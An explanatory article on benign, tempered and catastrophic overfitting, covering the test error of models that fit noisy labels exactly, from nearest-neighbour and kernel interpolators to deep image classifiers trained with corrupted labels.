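# Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting: the test error of models that fit noisy training data exactly

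## The question and the three possible outcomes

A machine-learning model overfits when it has adapted so closely to its training examples that it predicts worse on new ones. Large neural networks often reproduce every training label, wrong ones included, and still predict well on new data, although textbooks had for decades treated a perfect fit to imperfect data as a clear case of overfitting. Overfitting by a model that fits noisy data exactly can be benign, tempered or catastrophic, depending on what happens to its error on new data as the training set grows. It is benign if the error falls to the lowest level that any predictor could reach, tempered if the error settles somewhere above that level, and catastrophic if the error grows without bound or ends up no better than random guessing. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) proposed this three-way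 division because ordinary image classifiers matched neither the benign nor the catastrophic outcome, the two that theorists had mostly discussed.

### Ten examples, two of them wrong

We can define the terms with a very small data set. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0.5 and 10.5, and the true label is + for numbers above 5.5 and − for the rest. We record ten examples, and each recorded label has a probability p = 0.2 of being flipped. In this sample, the labels of 3 and 8 are flipped.

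| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | − | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | + | + |
| Recorded label | − | − | + | − | − | + | + | − | + | + |

Label noise is the part of a recorded label that the input does not determine. Here the noise consists of flipped labels. In regression, where labels are numbers, it is a random error with mean zero and variance σ² added to the true value. A model interpolates when it reproduces every recorded label, so an interpolating model has to predict + at 3 and − at 8.

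Suppose new inputs are spread evenly over the whole range and their labels flip at the same rate as the training labels. Even the true rule, which is the best possible predictor, disagrees with a fifth of the new labels, because the flips are unpredictable. This lowest possible test error, 0.2, is called the Bayes risk.

Now take two models that both interpolate. The first follows the true rule everywhere except at exactly 3 and 8, where it repeats the recorded label. A new input almost never lands on those two points, so this spiky model has a test error of 0.2, the same as the true rule. The second model copies the label of the nearest training example. It disagrees with the true rule from 2.5 to 3.5 and from 7.5 to 8.5, a fifth of the range, so its clean test error, the error against noise-free labels, is 0.2. Its error against noisy test labels is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Excess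 risk is test error minus Bayes risk, so the copying model has an excess risk of 0.12 and the spiky model has none.

The same arithmetic works for any binary task in which every label flips with the same probability p. If C is the clean test error and R the error against noisy labels, then

R = (1 − C)p + C(1 − p) = p + (1 − 2p)C.

The excess risk is R − p = (1 − 2p)C, so the clean error is C = (R − p)/(1 − 2p). For p below one half, excess risk goes to zero exactly when clean error does, but the two can have very different values. At p = 0.4, for example, a clean error of 0.2 corresponds to an excess risk of only 0.04. Some papers report excess risk and others report clean error, so their figures often need converting before comparison. In regression with squared error, the two are equal because fresh noise adds σ² to the clean error.

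Interpolating models still differ in test error with more data and ordinary methods. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) built a binary task in which one feature with eight values determines the true label and sixteen random bits are irrelevant. Labels flip with probability 0.2 for half of the inputs and 0.1 for the other half, so the Bayes risk is 0.15. Nikolaou trained five learning methods on 4,096 examples each. All five reached a training error of 0.001, so training error could not be used to rank them. Their excess risks were 0.005 for a random forest, 0.064 for gradient boosting, 0.125 for the nearest-neighbour rule and 0.131 for a full-depth decision tree. The fifth method, which Nikolaou designed to keep the training labels in a look-up table and take a majority vote at every other input, had an excess risk of 0.001.

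### Why classical statistics expected failure

The standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman warns that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, traces much of this expectation to how statisticians used to set up the problem, often testing a model at its training inputs with freshly drawn labels. Interpolation cannot be harmless in that setting, because the model predicts the old label, which carries noise of variance σ², while the new label carries independent noise of the same variance. The expected squared difference is therefore 2σ², twice what the best predictor achieves, for interpolating models of any size and any number of examples.

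This calculation does not apply at new inputs, because a model can behave differently there than at the training points. The spiky model above is an extreme example. Curth adds that the old warning still holds when training inputs recur at test time, for instance when a survey records a continuous characteristic in a few coarse categories, so that many people share the same input.

Learning theory gave a second reason for pessimism. Its central guarantee is that if a class of models has finite capacity, roughly a limit on how many labellings of a data set the class can fit, then with enough data, training error and test error are very probably close for every model in the class at once. An interpolating model has zero training error, but its test error is at least the Bayes risk. If the Bayes risk is 0.2, the gap between the two errors is at least 0.2 however much data there is, so no bound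 on the gap can fall below 0.2. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that this does not contradict the theory. The theorems give conditions under which the gap is small with high probability, and a model outside those conditions may still predict well.

Peter Bartlett and colleagues popularised the term "benign overfitting" in 2020 with a paper on linear regression. Curth objects that the dictionary sense of "overfitting" already implies harm, and prefers "benign interpolation". The older phrase remains standard, and in this literature "overfitting" usually means only an exact fit to noisy data.

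### Networks that fit random labels

Experiments in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016; published 2017) made the problem urgent. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, with a random one. They then trained standard image classifiers with the same settings as for the true labels. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, which is chance level for ten classes. With the true labels, also without explicit measures against overfitting, it reached 100% in training and 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random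 labels. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that networks' almost exact fit to random labels rules out one defence of the classical account, which is that training only reaches a small, simple part of the functions a network can express. A simple set of reachable functions would not contain such a fit.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the cases in between, replacing each CIFAR-10 label with a random class at a probability anywhere from 0 to 1. The networks fitted every training set perfectly, noise included, while still learning from the signal that was left. Test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, up to 90% when all labels were random. Since the number of images stayed the same, the experiment doesn't show whether the harm from noise would shrink with more data, which is what separates benign from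 tempered overfitting.

### Many exact fits, one trained model

A flexible enough model can fit the same training data exactly in more than one way. For example, consider a linear model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with input (1, 2) and label 5. The weights (5, 0) and (1, 2) both fit the example exactly, but at the new input (1, 0) they predict 5 and 1. When a linear model has more coordinates than examples (d > n) and the training inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many weight vectors fit all the labels.

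The training method determines which exact fit the model reaches. Zhang and colleagues analyzed stochastic gradient descent, the usual algorithm, which adjusts the weights slightly after each example. In a linear model, every adjustment is a multiple of a training input, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of training inputs. Only one such combination fits all the labels, and it is also the shortest weight vector among all exact fits. In the example it is (1, 2). Any other exact fit adds a vector perpendicular to every training input, which leaves the training predictions unchanged but makes the weight vector longer. For instance, (5, 0) is (1, 2) plus (4, −2).

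Such a solution is a minimum-norm interpolator. The idea extends beyond linear models to any class of functions with a norm, a number that measures the size of a function. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (Zhou, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) defines the minimum-norm interpolator as the function of smallest norm among those with zero training error. Ridge regression trades training error against a penalty on the norm, and its solution approaches this interpolator as the penalty goes to zero, which is why the interpolator is also called "ridgeless".

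A small norm does not guarantee good prediction. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues obtained a test error of 1.2% from a minimum-norm solution with norm about 220. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet filter, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties the low norm of an individual model to good prediction in general, so expecting the smallest-norm fit to predict well means making an assumption about the task.

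### The formal definitions

Mallinar and colleagues define the outcomes for learning procedures, which are rules that fix which model to output for each training set of each size n. A procedure may change with n, for example by using a wider network when there is more data. Rₙ is the test error after n examples, averaged over the random draw of the training set and any randomness in training. B is the Bayes risk, and K is the number of classes, all equally common. Limits are taken as n → ∞.

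| Outcome | Regression (squared error) | K-class classification |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | lim Rₙ = B | lim Rₙ = B |
| Tempered | B < lim Rₙ < ∞ | B < lim Rₙ < 1 − 1/K |
| Catastrophic | lim Rₙ = ∞ | lim Rₙ = 1 − 1/K |

The value 1 − 1/K is the error of a uniformly random guess, 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten. In principle the limit might not exist, though Mallinar and colleagues know of no reasonable method for which that happens. The table also covers methods that do not interpolate, whose behavior they call benign, tempered or catastrophic "fitting". Statisticians call benign fitting consistency, and benign overfitting is consistency achieved by a method that interpolates. The test error of 0.32 in the ten-example data set comes from a single small training set, so it does not determine the limit.

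Mallinar and colleagues use a noise profile, which plots the limit of the test error, as the number of training examples n grows, against the strength of the noise added to the training labels. Noise strength is a flip probability in classification and a variance in regression. With two classes and clean test labels, the profile of a benign procedure stays at zero for every flip probability below one half. The profile of a tempered procedure that learns the task when there is no noise starts at zero and rises. Experimenters can't train on infinitely many examples, so they plot the curves for several increasing values of n and look for where they settle, as Mallinar and colleagues did for deep networks.

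Later papers have found two problems with the table. One is the catastrophic row for classification. On a task where 30% of inputs are truly −, a predictor that fits the training labels and answers + everywhere else has a clean error of 0.3, so the table classes it as tempered, although it has learned nothing. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, therefore call a method catastrophic if, for some task, its clean error stays above a positive constant that does not depend on p. For tempered overfitting they require the clean error to stay below a bound that shrinks to zero as p does, so it must be small when few labels are wrong. The original definition does not guarantee this.

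The finite excess risk in the tempered row need not come from fitting noise, because a model class too limited to contain the true function also ends above the Bayes risk. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide the test error of the interpolating model by that of the same model with the best possible ridge penalty. This ratio, their cost of overfitting, separates the harm done by the exact fit from the difficulty of the task.

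"Catastrophic overfitting" has an unrelated meaning in adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately misleading inputs. *Fast is better than free* (2020) uses the term for a sudden drop to 0% accuracy against a strong attack.

### Which limit?

Because the definitions contain a limit, a statement such as "neural networks overfit benignly" is incomplete unless it specifies a learning procedure, a data distribution and how the problem changes as n grows. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) treats benign overfitting as a property of a sequence of learning problems, in which the dimension d, the signal and the noise level may all change with n. Mallinar and colleagues keep the task and its dimension fixed and let only n grow, which they consider the realistic case. Much of the earlier work instead keeps n below d or lets both grow in proportion.

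Whether d is fixed or grows with n can change whether overfitting is benign. Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024), in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression*, studied a minimum-norm method that predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. With d fixed, the method never reaches the Bayes risk, no matter how it is tuned, and with enough noise it does worse than a model that always predicts zero. When d grows with n, its overfitting can be benign. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites a similar contrast for two-layer networks on data whose true label is constant, where overfitting is benign when d is larger than about n² log n and tempered when d = 1.

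Collecting more photographs of the same size increases n but not d, which favours the fixed-dimension limit. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d is 3,072, while n is 50,000. A condition like d > n² log n would require more than 25 billion numbers per image. But a fixed-dimension limit may set in only at sample sizes far beyond any real data set. In Mallinar and colleagues' experiments with the Gaussian kernel, a higher input dimension lowered the error at a given n and raised the n at which the error began to diverge.

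## How far one wrong label spreads: nearest neighbours, straight lines and weighted averages

The two models of the ten-example data set differed only in how much of the input range each wrong label affected, which was a single point for the spiky model and a tenth of the range for the copying model. The same quantity matters in large data sets. With n examples and flip probability p, a training set has about pn wrong labels. If each spoils the prediction on a share 1/n of new inputs, the clean error is about p. More data cannot reduce it, because the regions shrink as fast as the number of wrong labels grows. For benign overfitting, the region around each wrong label has to shrink faster than 1/n. For a few old, simple methods, we can work out the size of this region by hand.

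### Copying the nearest label

The copying model follows the one-nearest-neighbour rule. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart found the rule's limiting error in 1967. In d dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest example shrinks like n^(−1/d), so with enough data the neighbour has the same true label as the new input, except very close to a boundary between classes. The prediction then disagrees with the true label only if the neighbour's label has flipped, so the clean error is p. Putting C = p into the earlier formula gives the error against noisy test labels:

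R = p + (1 − 2p)p = 2p(1 − p).

When each label is flipped with probability p = 0.1, the limiting test error of the one-nearest-neighbour rule, 2p(1 − p), is 0.18. The Bayes risk is 0.1, so the excess risk is 0.08. The error against the clean labels is 0.1. If the flip probability varies between inputs, the limit is the average of 2p(1 − p) over them. This average never exceeds 2B(1 − B), where B is the Bayes risk (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018, *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*), so the rule's overfitting is tempered.

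A majority vote among the k nearest examples reduces the error quickly as k increases. At p = 0.1, the chance that most of the k labels have flipped is 10% for k = 1, 2.8% for k = 3 and 0.9% for k = 5. In general it is at most e^(−2k(1/2 − p)²). A fixed k still leaves a constant error. If k grows with n but more slowly, the error goes to zero. Mallinar and colleagues list k proportional to log n among their benign methods, so very slow growth is enough. The natural logarithm of n rises only from about 7 at a thousand examples to about 14 at a million.

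However, the vote reaches the Bayes risk by giving up the exact fit to the training data. At a training input with a flipped label, the other neighbours usually outvote that label, so the model does not reproduce it.

### Straight lines and triangles

For regression, a single formula covers many methods. Suppose a method predicts a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. The noise in the labels is independent with variance σ², and a weight w multiplies a variance by w². Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, accordingly write the harm from noise as

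noise cost = σ² × (sum of the squared weights), averaged over new inputs.

The rest of the excess risk is the error the method would make with noise-free labels. For methods that use only nearby examples, this error vanishes as the examples become denser. The nearest-neighbour rule puts weight 1 on one label, so noise adds σ² to its excess risk. Averaging k neighbours puts weight 1/k on each label, so noise adds σ²/k.

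When inputs lie on a line, a model can fit the training data exactly by joining neighbouring points with straight segments. Its prediction a fraction t of the way across a gap gives weight 1 − t to the left label and t to the right one. Label noise therefore adds σ²(t² + (1 − t)²) to the expected squared error, which is σ² at a training point and σ²/2 in the middle of the gap. Each of t² and (1 − t)² averages 1/3 over the gap, so the average added error is 2σ²/3. This average does not depend on the length of the gap, so more data does not reduce it, and the overfitting is tempered. In one dimension, a minimum-norm method with the Laplace kernel produces nearly the same lines.

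In binary classification, joining the training points with straight lines has no advantage over copying the nearest label. If the labels are 0 and 1 and we predict 1 wherever the line is above one half, the prediction changes at the midpoint between neighbouring points with different labels, exactly as it does for the nearest-neighbour rule.

The two methods differ more in higher dimensions. With two-dimensional inputs, we divide the plane into triangles with training points at the corners and lay a flat surface over each triangle. In d dimensions the pieces are simplices, which have d + 1 corners, and Belkin and colleagues call the method simplicial interpolation. The prediction at a new input is a weighted average of the d + 1 corner labels, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For a random point in a simplex, each squared weight averages 2/((d + 1)(d + 2)), so label noise adds 2σ²/(d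 + 2) to the test error. That is 2σ²/3 for d = 1, as before, σ²/2 for d = 2 and σ²/6 for d = 10. Belkin and colleagues proved that the limiting excess error is at most 2σ²/(d + 2) for inputs spread uniformly over a convex region with flat sides.

The gain in classification is larger. Suppose one corner of a simplex has a wrong label and the others are right. The simplicial prediction is wrong only where that corner's weight exceeds one half. These points form a half-size copy of the simplex, with 1/2^d of its volume. The nearest-neighbour rule is wrong on about 1/d of the volume. In ten dimensions, the wrong share is about one thousandth for the simplicial prediction and one tenth for the nearest-neighbour rule. If the flip probability stays clearly below one half everywhere, the excess risk of simplicial interpolation shrinks exponentially with d, while the nearest-neighbour limit does not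 improve.

Simplicial interpolation is nevertheless tempered for every fixed d. It needs a lot of data to get near its limiting test error, because the simplices must be small compared with the scale on which the true function varies. Distances between neighbouring examples shrink like n^(−1/d), so halving them in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as many examples.

### One polynomial through every point

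Exactly one polynomial of degree at most n − 1 passes through n points with different inputs. Its predictions are also weighted sums of the labels, but the weights can be far larger than 1. The weight on each label is itself a polynomial in the new input. It equals 1 at that label's own input and 0 at all the other training inputs, but it can swing widely between them.

When the same inputs, 1 to 10, have numerical labels, the polynomial's prediction at 1.5 puts weight 0.19 on the label at 1, 1.67 on the label at 2 and −3.34 on the label at 5. A distant label therefore has more influence than either neighbour. Label noise adds σ² times the sum of the squared weights to the expected squared error, which is 37.7σ² for the polynomial and 0.5σ² for a straight line between the two neighbours. In the middle, at 5.5, noise adds only 0.77σ² to the polynomial's error, so the extra error is concentrated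 near the ends.

When a polynomial passes through all n examples, the weight on a single label can grow very fast with n. With twenty examples at x = 1, 2, ..., 20, the prediction at 1.5 puts a weight of about 700 on the label at 10, so an error of 0.1 in that label moves the prediction by about 70. Mallinar and colleagues use polynomial interpolation to illustrate catastrophic overfitting.

### Averages that fit every label

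A weighted average can fit every label and still average over many neighbours. One such average weights each training example by 1/r^β, where r is its distance from the new input and β is a positive number, and then scales the weights to add up to 1. As the new input approaches a training example, that example's scaled weight approaches 1 and the prediction approaches its label. The average therefore interpolates for every β. This method is a Nadaraya–Watson estimator with a singular kernel, a similarity function that is infinite at distance zero.

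The exponent β controls how local the average is. In d dimensions, the i-th nearest example is typically at a distance proportional to (i/n)^(1/d), so its share of the total weight is proportional to i^(−β/d). The table gives these shares, assuming every example is at its typical distance.

| β/d | Nearest example, n = 1,000 | Nearest example, n = 1,000,000 | Farther half of the examples, n = 1,000 | Farther half of the examples, n = 1,000,000 |
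|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 61% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 13% | 7% | 9% | 5% |
| 1/2 | 1.6% | 0.05% | 30% | 29% |

When β is above d, a few neighbours keep a fixed share of the weight however much data there is, so a wrong label among them continues to affect the prediction. When β is below d, distant examples keep a fixed share. Both shares go to zero only when β = d. In that case, as the data grows, the average uses more examples from a smaller neighbourhood.

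Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Adam Krzyżak proved in 1998 that the case β = d is benign. In classification this holds for every flip probability below one half. For regression, *Consistent Interpolating Ensembles via the Manifold-Hilbert Kernel* (2022) states the conditions: bounded labels and continuously distributed inputs. A rough calculation shows how the method avoids the nearest-neighbour limit. The total weight of the other examples is proportional to n ln n, so one label outweighs all the rest only in a region whose volume is proportional to 1/(n ln n). This volume shrinks only slightly faster than 1/n, so going from a thousand examples to a million only halves the harm from wrong labels.

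For β above d, Barzilai and colleagues proved that the clean error lies between a power of p and p times a logarithmic factor, so the overfitting is tempered. They argue that the prediction effectively depends on a fixed number k of nearest examples, where k is determined by β/d. The prediction can be wrong only if at least one of those k labels has flipped, which has probability at most kp, and it is certainly wrong if all of them have, which has probability p^k.

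For β below d, Barzilai and colleagues constructed a task in which a small ball of inputs with true label − is surrounded by a distant ring that contains most of the data and has true label +. Inside the ball, the combined weight of the ring exceeds that of the nearby examples, so the method predicts +. The error does not shrink with n or p, and they call this catastrophic, though it would count as tempered under the original definition of Mallinar and colleagues. The polynomial fails by magnifying noise, whereas this average smooths away both the noise and the true pattern, so it would fail even with clean labels.

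Simulations with 2,000 examples gave similar results. In one dimension, Barzilai and colleagues placed 10% of the inputs in a − region and 90% in a separate + region. For β below 1, the clean error quickly reached 0.1 at every noise level, meaning the method misclassified the whole − region. For β above 1, the error rose gradually, and it rose less when p was small. In a second simulation, the inputs lay on the surface of a sphere in three-dimensional space, and the best exponent was 2, the dimension of the surface. When the true dimension of the data is unknown, it is therefore safer to overestimate it than to underestimate it, since an exponent that is too large adds little error when few labels are wrong.

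The exponent no longer needs one exact value if the average ignores distant examples. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, used weights proportional to 1/r^a inside a radius h and zero outside it, with a below d/2. The radius sets the amount of averaging, and the infinite weight at distance zero only ensures the exact fit. Noise adds at most a constant times σ²/(nh^d) to the excess risk, or roughly σ² divided by the number of examples within the radius. A larger h reduces this term but blurs the true function. With the best choice of h, the excess risk falls at the fastest rate that any method, interpolating or not, can guarantee for functions of the same smoothness.

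For a function with bounded slope on the interval from 0 to 1, that choice of h is about n^(−1/3). With 1,000 examples, h is 0.1 and each prediction averages about 200 labels. At a = 0.49 and p = 0.1, a wrong label outweighs the others only within a distance of about a millionth, while neighbouring examples are about a thousandth apart. The fitted curve follows the true function closely, with a very thin spike at each wrong label.

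Such spikes are harmless on average, but they occur throughout the input space. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra point out that if every label has some chance of being flipped, mislabelled training points come arbitrarily close to every possible input as the training set grows. Any interpolating classifier, even a benign one, then misclassifies some point close to any given input. They suggest this as one explanation for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. A directed search can find these points even though a random search almost never would.

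### Storing noise and expressing it

All the interpolating methods above fit the same wrong labels. In November 2026, Nikolaou measured this by separating the noise a model stores from the noise it expresses. Storage is the information the trained model holds about its training labels once the inputs are known. Anyone who has an interpolating model and its training inputs can recover every label, so the model stores all of the label noise. In the task with one informative feature and sixteen irrelevant bits, the noise is 0.595 bits per example, so with 4,096 examples every interpolating method stores about 2,437 bits, whatever its test error.

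Expressed information is the entropy of a method's predictions at one new input when the method is trained many times, each time on a fresh training set. It is 0 bits if every training set leads to the same answer, and 1 bit if two answers each come up half the time. Nikolaou's five methods had the same training error, and they rank in the same order by expressed information as by excess risk.

| Method | Expressed information (bits) | Excess risk |
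|---|---|---|
| Look-up table with majority vote | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

Suppose there are two classes and a method's most common prediction at some input is the right one. If π is the probability that a training set leads the method to the other answer, the excess risk at that input is exactly (1 − 2p)π. For the nearest-neighbour rule π tends to p, which gives p(1 − 2p), as in Cover and Hart's formula. In Nikolaou's task, with its flip probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the limit is 0.10. The measured excess is higher, at 0.125, probably because the training set has only 4,096 of the 524,288 possible inputs, so the nearest example often has a different value of the informative feature.

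A method can also be wrong because its most common prediction across training sets is wrong. The inverse-distance average with β below d has this problem. Inside the small − region, it predicts + for almost every training set, so its predictions there barely vary but are still wrong. Nikolaou uses the term "catastrophic" only for this kind of persistent error.

With a majority vote among independently trained copies, wrong labels show up in predictions exponentially less often as the number of copies grows, but the vote cannot correct a wrong answer that the copies share. The trees in a random forest are not independent, because they have all been trained on much the same wrong labels, so averaging them need not make overfitting benign. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra showed that in one dimension, averaging infinitely many interpolating trees with random split points gives exactly the straight-line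 interpolation between training points, for which noise adds 2σ²/3 to the test error.

Expression can be measured without correct labels, so it can help to choose between models when clean labels are scarce. Nikolaou trained each of six flexible candidates on two separate halves of a noisy data set and picked the one whose two versions disagreed least on unlabelled inputs. Over 225 trials on 15 real data sets, the clean error of the chosen model was on average 0.0055 above that of the best candidate, compared with 0.0136 when the model was chosen by its error on a held-out fifth of the noisy data. The halves must not overlap, because two models trained on the same wrong label tend to agree on it.

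The method favours rigid models, which give the same wrong answer on every training set, and it cannot detect errors that all candidates share. When labels flipped more often in one direction than the other, it did slightly worse than five-fold cross-validation (0.0121 against 0.0100).

On the same artificial task, Nikolaou also trained a neural network with one layer of 512 units until it interpolated. As the training set grew from 256 to 4,096 examples, the random forest's expressed information fell towards zero, while the network's rose from 0.35 to 0.47 bits. The network's excess risk also rose, from 0.051 to 0.075.

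## What deep networks do when trained on noisy labels

Nikolaou's network had a single layer of 512 units and was trained on an artificial task. Mallinar and colleagues measured noise profiles for far larger networks trained on photographs. Their main network was a Wide ResNet 28-10, an image classifier with 28 layers and about 36.5 million weights. They trained it on two versions of CIFAR-10. One version kept all ten classes. The other grouped four kinds of animal into one class and four kinds of vehicle into another. It omitted frogs and horses to balance the two classes, which left 40,000 training images.

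Mallinar and colleagues replaced each label in a fraction p of the training images with a different class chosen at random. They tested values of p up to 0.5 with two classes and up to 0.9 with ten. They trained every network for 60 epochs, or passes through the training set. They left out weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, because both make it harder to fit the training labels exactly. Each point on their curves is the average of three runs, and the test labels are correct.

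As n grew, the curves of test error against p approached a limit close to a straight line with slope one. With 20% wrong labels, the network therefore misclassifies about 20% of new images, and adding more training images with the same share of wrong labels barely helps. With ten classes, a benign method's error would stay near zero up to p = 0.9, because the true class remains the most common label as long as 1 − p exceeds p/9, the share of each wrong class. Zhang and colleagues had already seen test error rise with label noise, but they tested only one training-set size.

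Tempered overfitting also appeared with other networks and other images. Mallinar and colleagues found tempered profiles for the same Wide ResNet on photographs of the house numbers 0 and 1, although stopping training early brought the error close to zero. A fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 units, trained to tell even from odd MNIST digits, also had a tempered profile after reaching 100% training accuracy. So did VGG-19, an older image classifier without the shortcut connections of a ResNet, on the ten-class CINIC-10 dataset. They had the resources for only one VGG-19 run, but had seen little variation between runs in other experiments.

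In the simplest task, the inputs were spread evenly over a sphere in ten-dimensional space, and the true label was always +1. Even with 360,000 examples, a three-layer network that fit a few flipped labels exactly did not learn to predict +1 everywhere.

### Copying the noise class by class

Mallinar and colleagues point out that the profiles could have had many other shapes. Two years earlier, Nakkiran and Bansal (*Distributional Generalization*, 2020) had found a more detailed form of the same behaviour. They labelled 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as animals or objects, then relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, so only 3% of all labels were wrong. A Wide ResNet trained to zero error on these labels classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects. It made few such mistakes on other animals, although the training labels did not distinguish cats from dogs or deer.

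In another experiment, they relabelled images of one CIFAR-10 class as a second class with probability p, and varied p from 0 to 1. The best possible predictor would never make this swap when p is below one half and would always make it when p is above one half. The network made the swap with a frequency close to p over the whole range. They also tried keeping each image's label with probability 0.5 and changing it to one of two alternatives, fixed for each class, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. The network's errors on new images had nearly the same pattern.

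Ordinary generalization means that a model's average error is about the same on training and test inputs. Distributional generalization extends this to a large family of statistics, such as the share of cats that the model classifies as objects. An interpolating model reproduces the recorded labels on its training inputs, including the noise. Its outputs on new inputs should therefore have about the same statistics as the noisy labels, as if the model drew a label at random instead of choosing the most likely one.

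Nakkiran and Bansal limit the family of statistics by what the model could learn. Let L be a division of the inputs into groups, for example the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Suppose a model of the same kind, trained on n examples labelled with their groups, puts a new input into the right group with probability at least 1 − ε. They conjecture that an interpolating model f then satisfies

(L(x), f(x)) ≈ (L(x), y),

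where x is a new input, y its noisy label, and ≈ means that the two sides give any event probabilities that differ by at most ε.

If L is the true class, the noisy label differs from L with probability p, so the network's prediction differs from L with probability between p − ε and p + ε. If more data makes the classes easier to learn from clean labels, ε shrinks and the clean error approaches p, which explains the slope of one.

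Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture for the nearest-neighbour rule, under the mild condition that the nearest neighbour of a random new input is distributed nearly like a random input. If the rule learns the groups with error ε, the neighbour belongs to the same group as the new input with probability 1 − ε, and its label is then a random draw from that group's noisy labels. They had no proof for networks, and they stated the conjecture for "natural" data distributions without defining the term.

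The conjecture also describes the errors networks make when nobody has deliberately added label noise. AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, picks the right ImageNet class for only 56.5% of test images, but it distinguishes dogs from everything else with 98.4% accuracy. Terriers make up 22.4% of ImageNet's dogs, and AlexNet labels 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, though often the wrong dogs.

Three exceptions help to explain the behaviour. A fully connected network did not confine its errors to cats, presumably because it cannot tell cats from dogs even with correct labels. A ResNet stopped early in training had not fitted the wrong cat labels. Groups of networks that vote, like random forests, came much closer to the best predictor, because the vote usually overrules the wrong labels that a single network copies.

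### Reading a limit from finite data

All of these curves come from finite training sets, and Mallinar and colleagues give an example of how misleading that can be. According to their theory, a minimum-norm method with the Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically in any fixed dimension, so its error must eventually grow without bound. They saw this happen on low-dimensional spheres, but saw no sign of it with one million examples on a sphere in about 1,000 dimensions. The Gaussian kernel's noise profile also looked tempered on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels.

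The number of products of coordinates gives an idea of how much data it might take for the divergence to appear. With 1,000 coordinates, there are about half a million products of two coordinates and about 167 million products of three, so a million examples are enough to fit the quadratic patterns in the data but far too few to fit the cubic ones.

If a method that must diverge can look tempered at a million examples, a flat curve at 40,000 photographs is weak evidence about the limit. The overfitting could also be benign in the limit. The inverse-distance average with β = d is benign, but its harm from wrong labels shrinks only like 1/ln n, or by about a fifth between 4,000 and 40,000 examples, which is easy to mistake for a plateau on a plot. The networks' curves do rule out a fast approach to the Bayes risk, which may be more useful to know for anyone with a data set of this size.

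Another difficulty is that Mallinar and colleagues kept the architecture the same as n grew, and a network of fixed size cannot fit an unlimited number of noisy labels. At some n it would stop interpolating, and the question would no longer apply. A procedure that interpolates at every n has to widen the network as the data grows. Nakkiran and Bansal expected such a procedure to stay above the Bayes risk too, but their experiments did not test this.

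Many experiments with noisy labels never reach interpolation. Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after randomly relabelling a quarter or half of the images. After 50 epochs, the network predicted the assigned wrong label for 7–11% of the mislabelled training images they checked, and the original label for 71–79%. The fully connected networks in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) had memorised 96–98% of the wrong labels after 200 epochs, but none of the runs with noise reached 99.9% training accuracy. Good test results from a run like Sun and colleagues' are weak evidence of benign overfitting, because the network had fitted little of the noise.

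Mallinar and colleagues list the moderate size of their data sets as a limitation, and they leave open whether interpolating networks overfit benignly or catastrophically on other tasks. "Tempered" best describes the overfitting of image classifiers at the sizes they tested, but applying that description to the limit of infinite data is an extrapolation.

### The correct rule inside the network

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 examined the internal representations of networks that had fitted wrong labels. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, trained networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The test error of the widest networks stayed above zero when the labels were noisy. To compare two networks, they found each test image's nearest neighbour in one network's hidden layer and checked how close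 the two images were in the other's. In very wide networks the neighbours matched almost perfectly, whether the networks had trained on clean or moderately noisy labels. In the layer that produces the class scores, the match worsened as the noise increased, so the wrong labels mainly affected that final layer.

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, a task with an exact rule. They used half of the 12,769 possible sums for training, with up to 80% of the answers wrong. Among networks large enough to fit the noise, wider ones generalised better. A network's width can therefore change how much the same wrong labels harm generalisation, which a noise profile for one fixed architecture cannot show.

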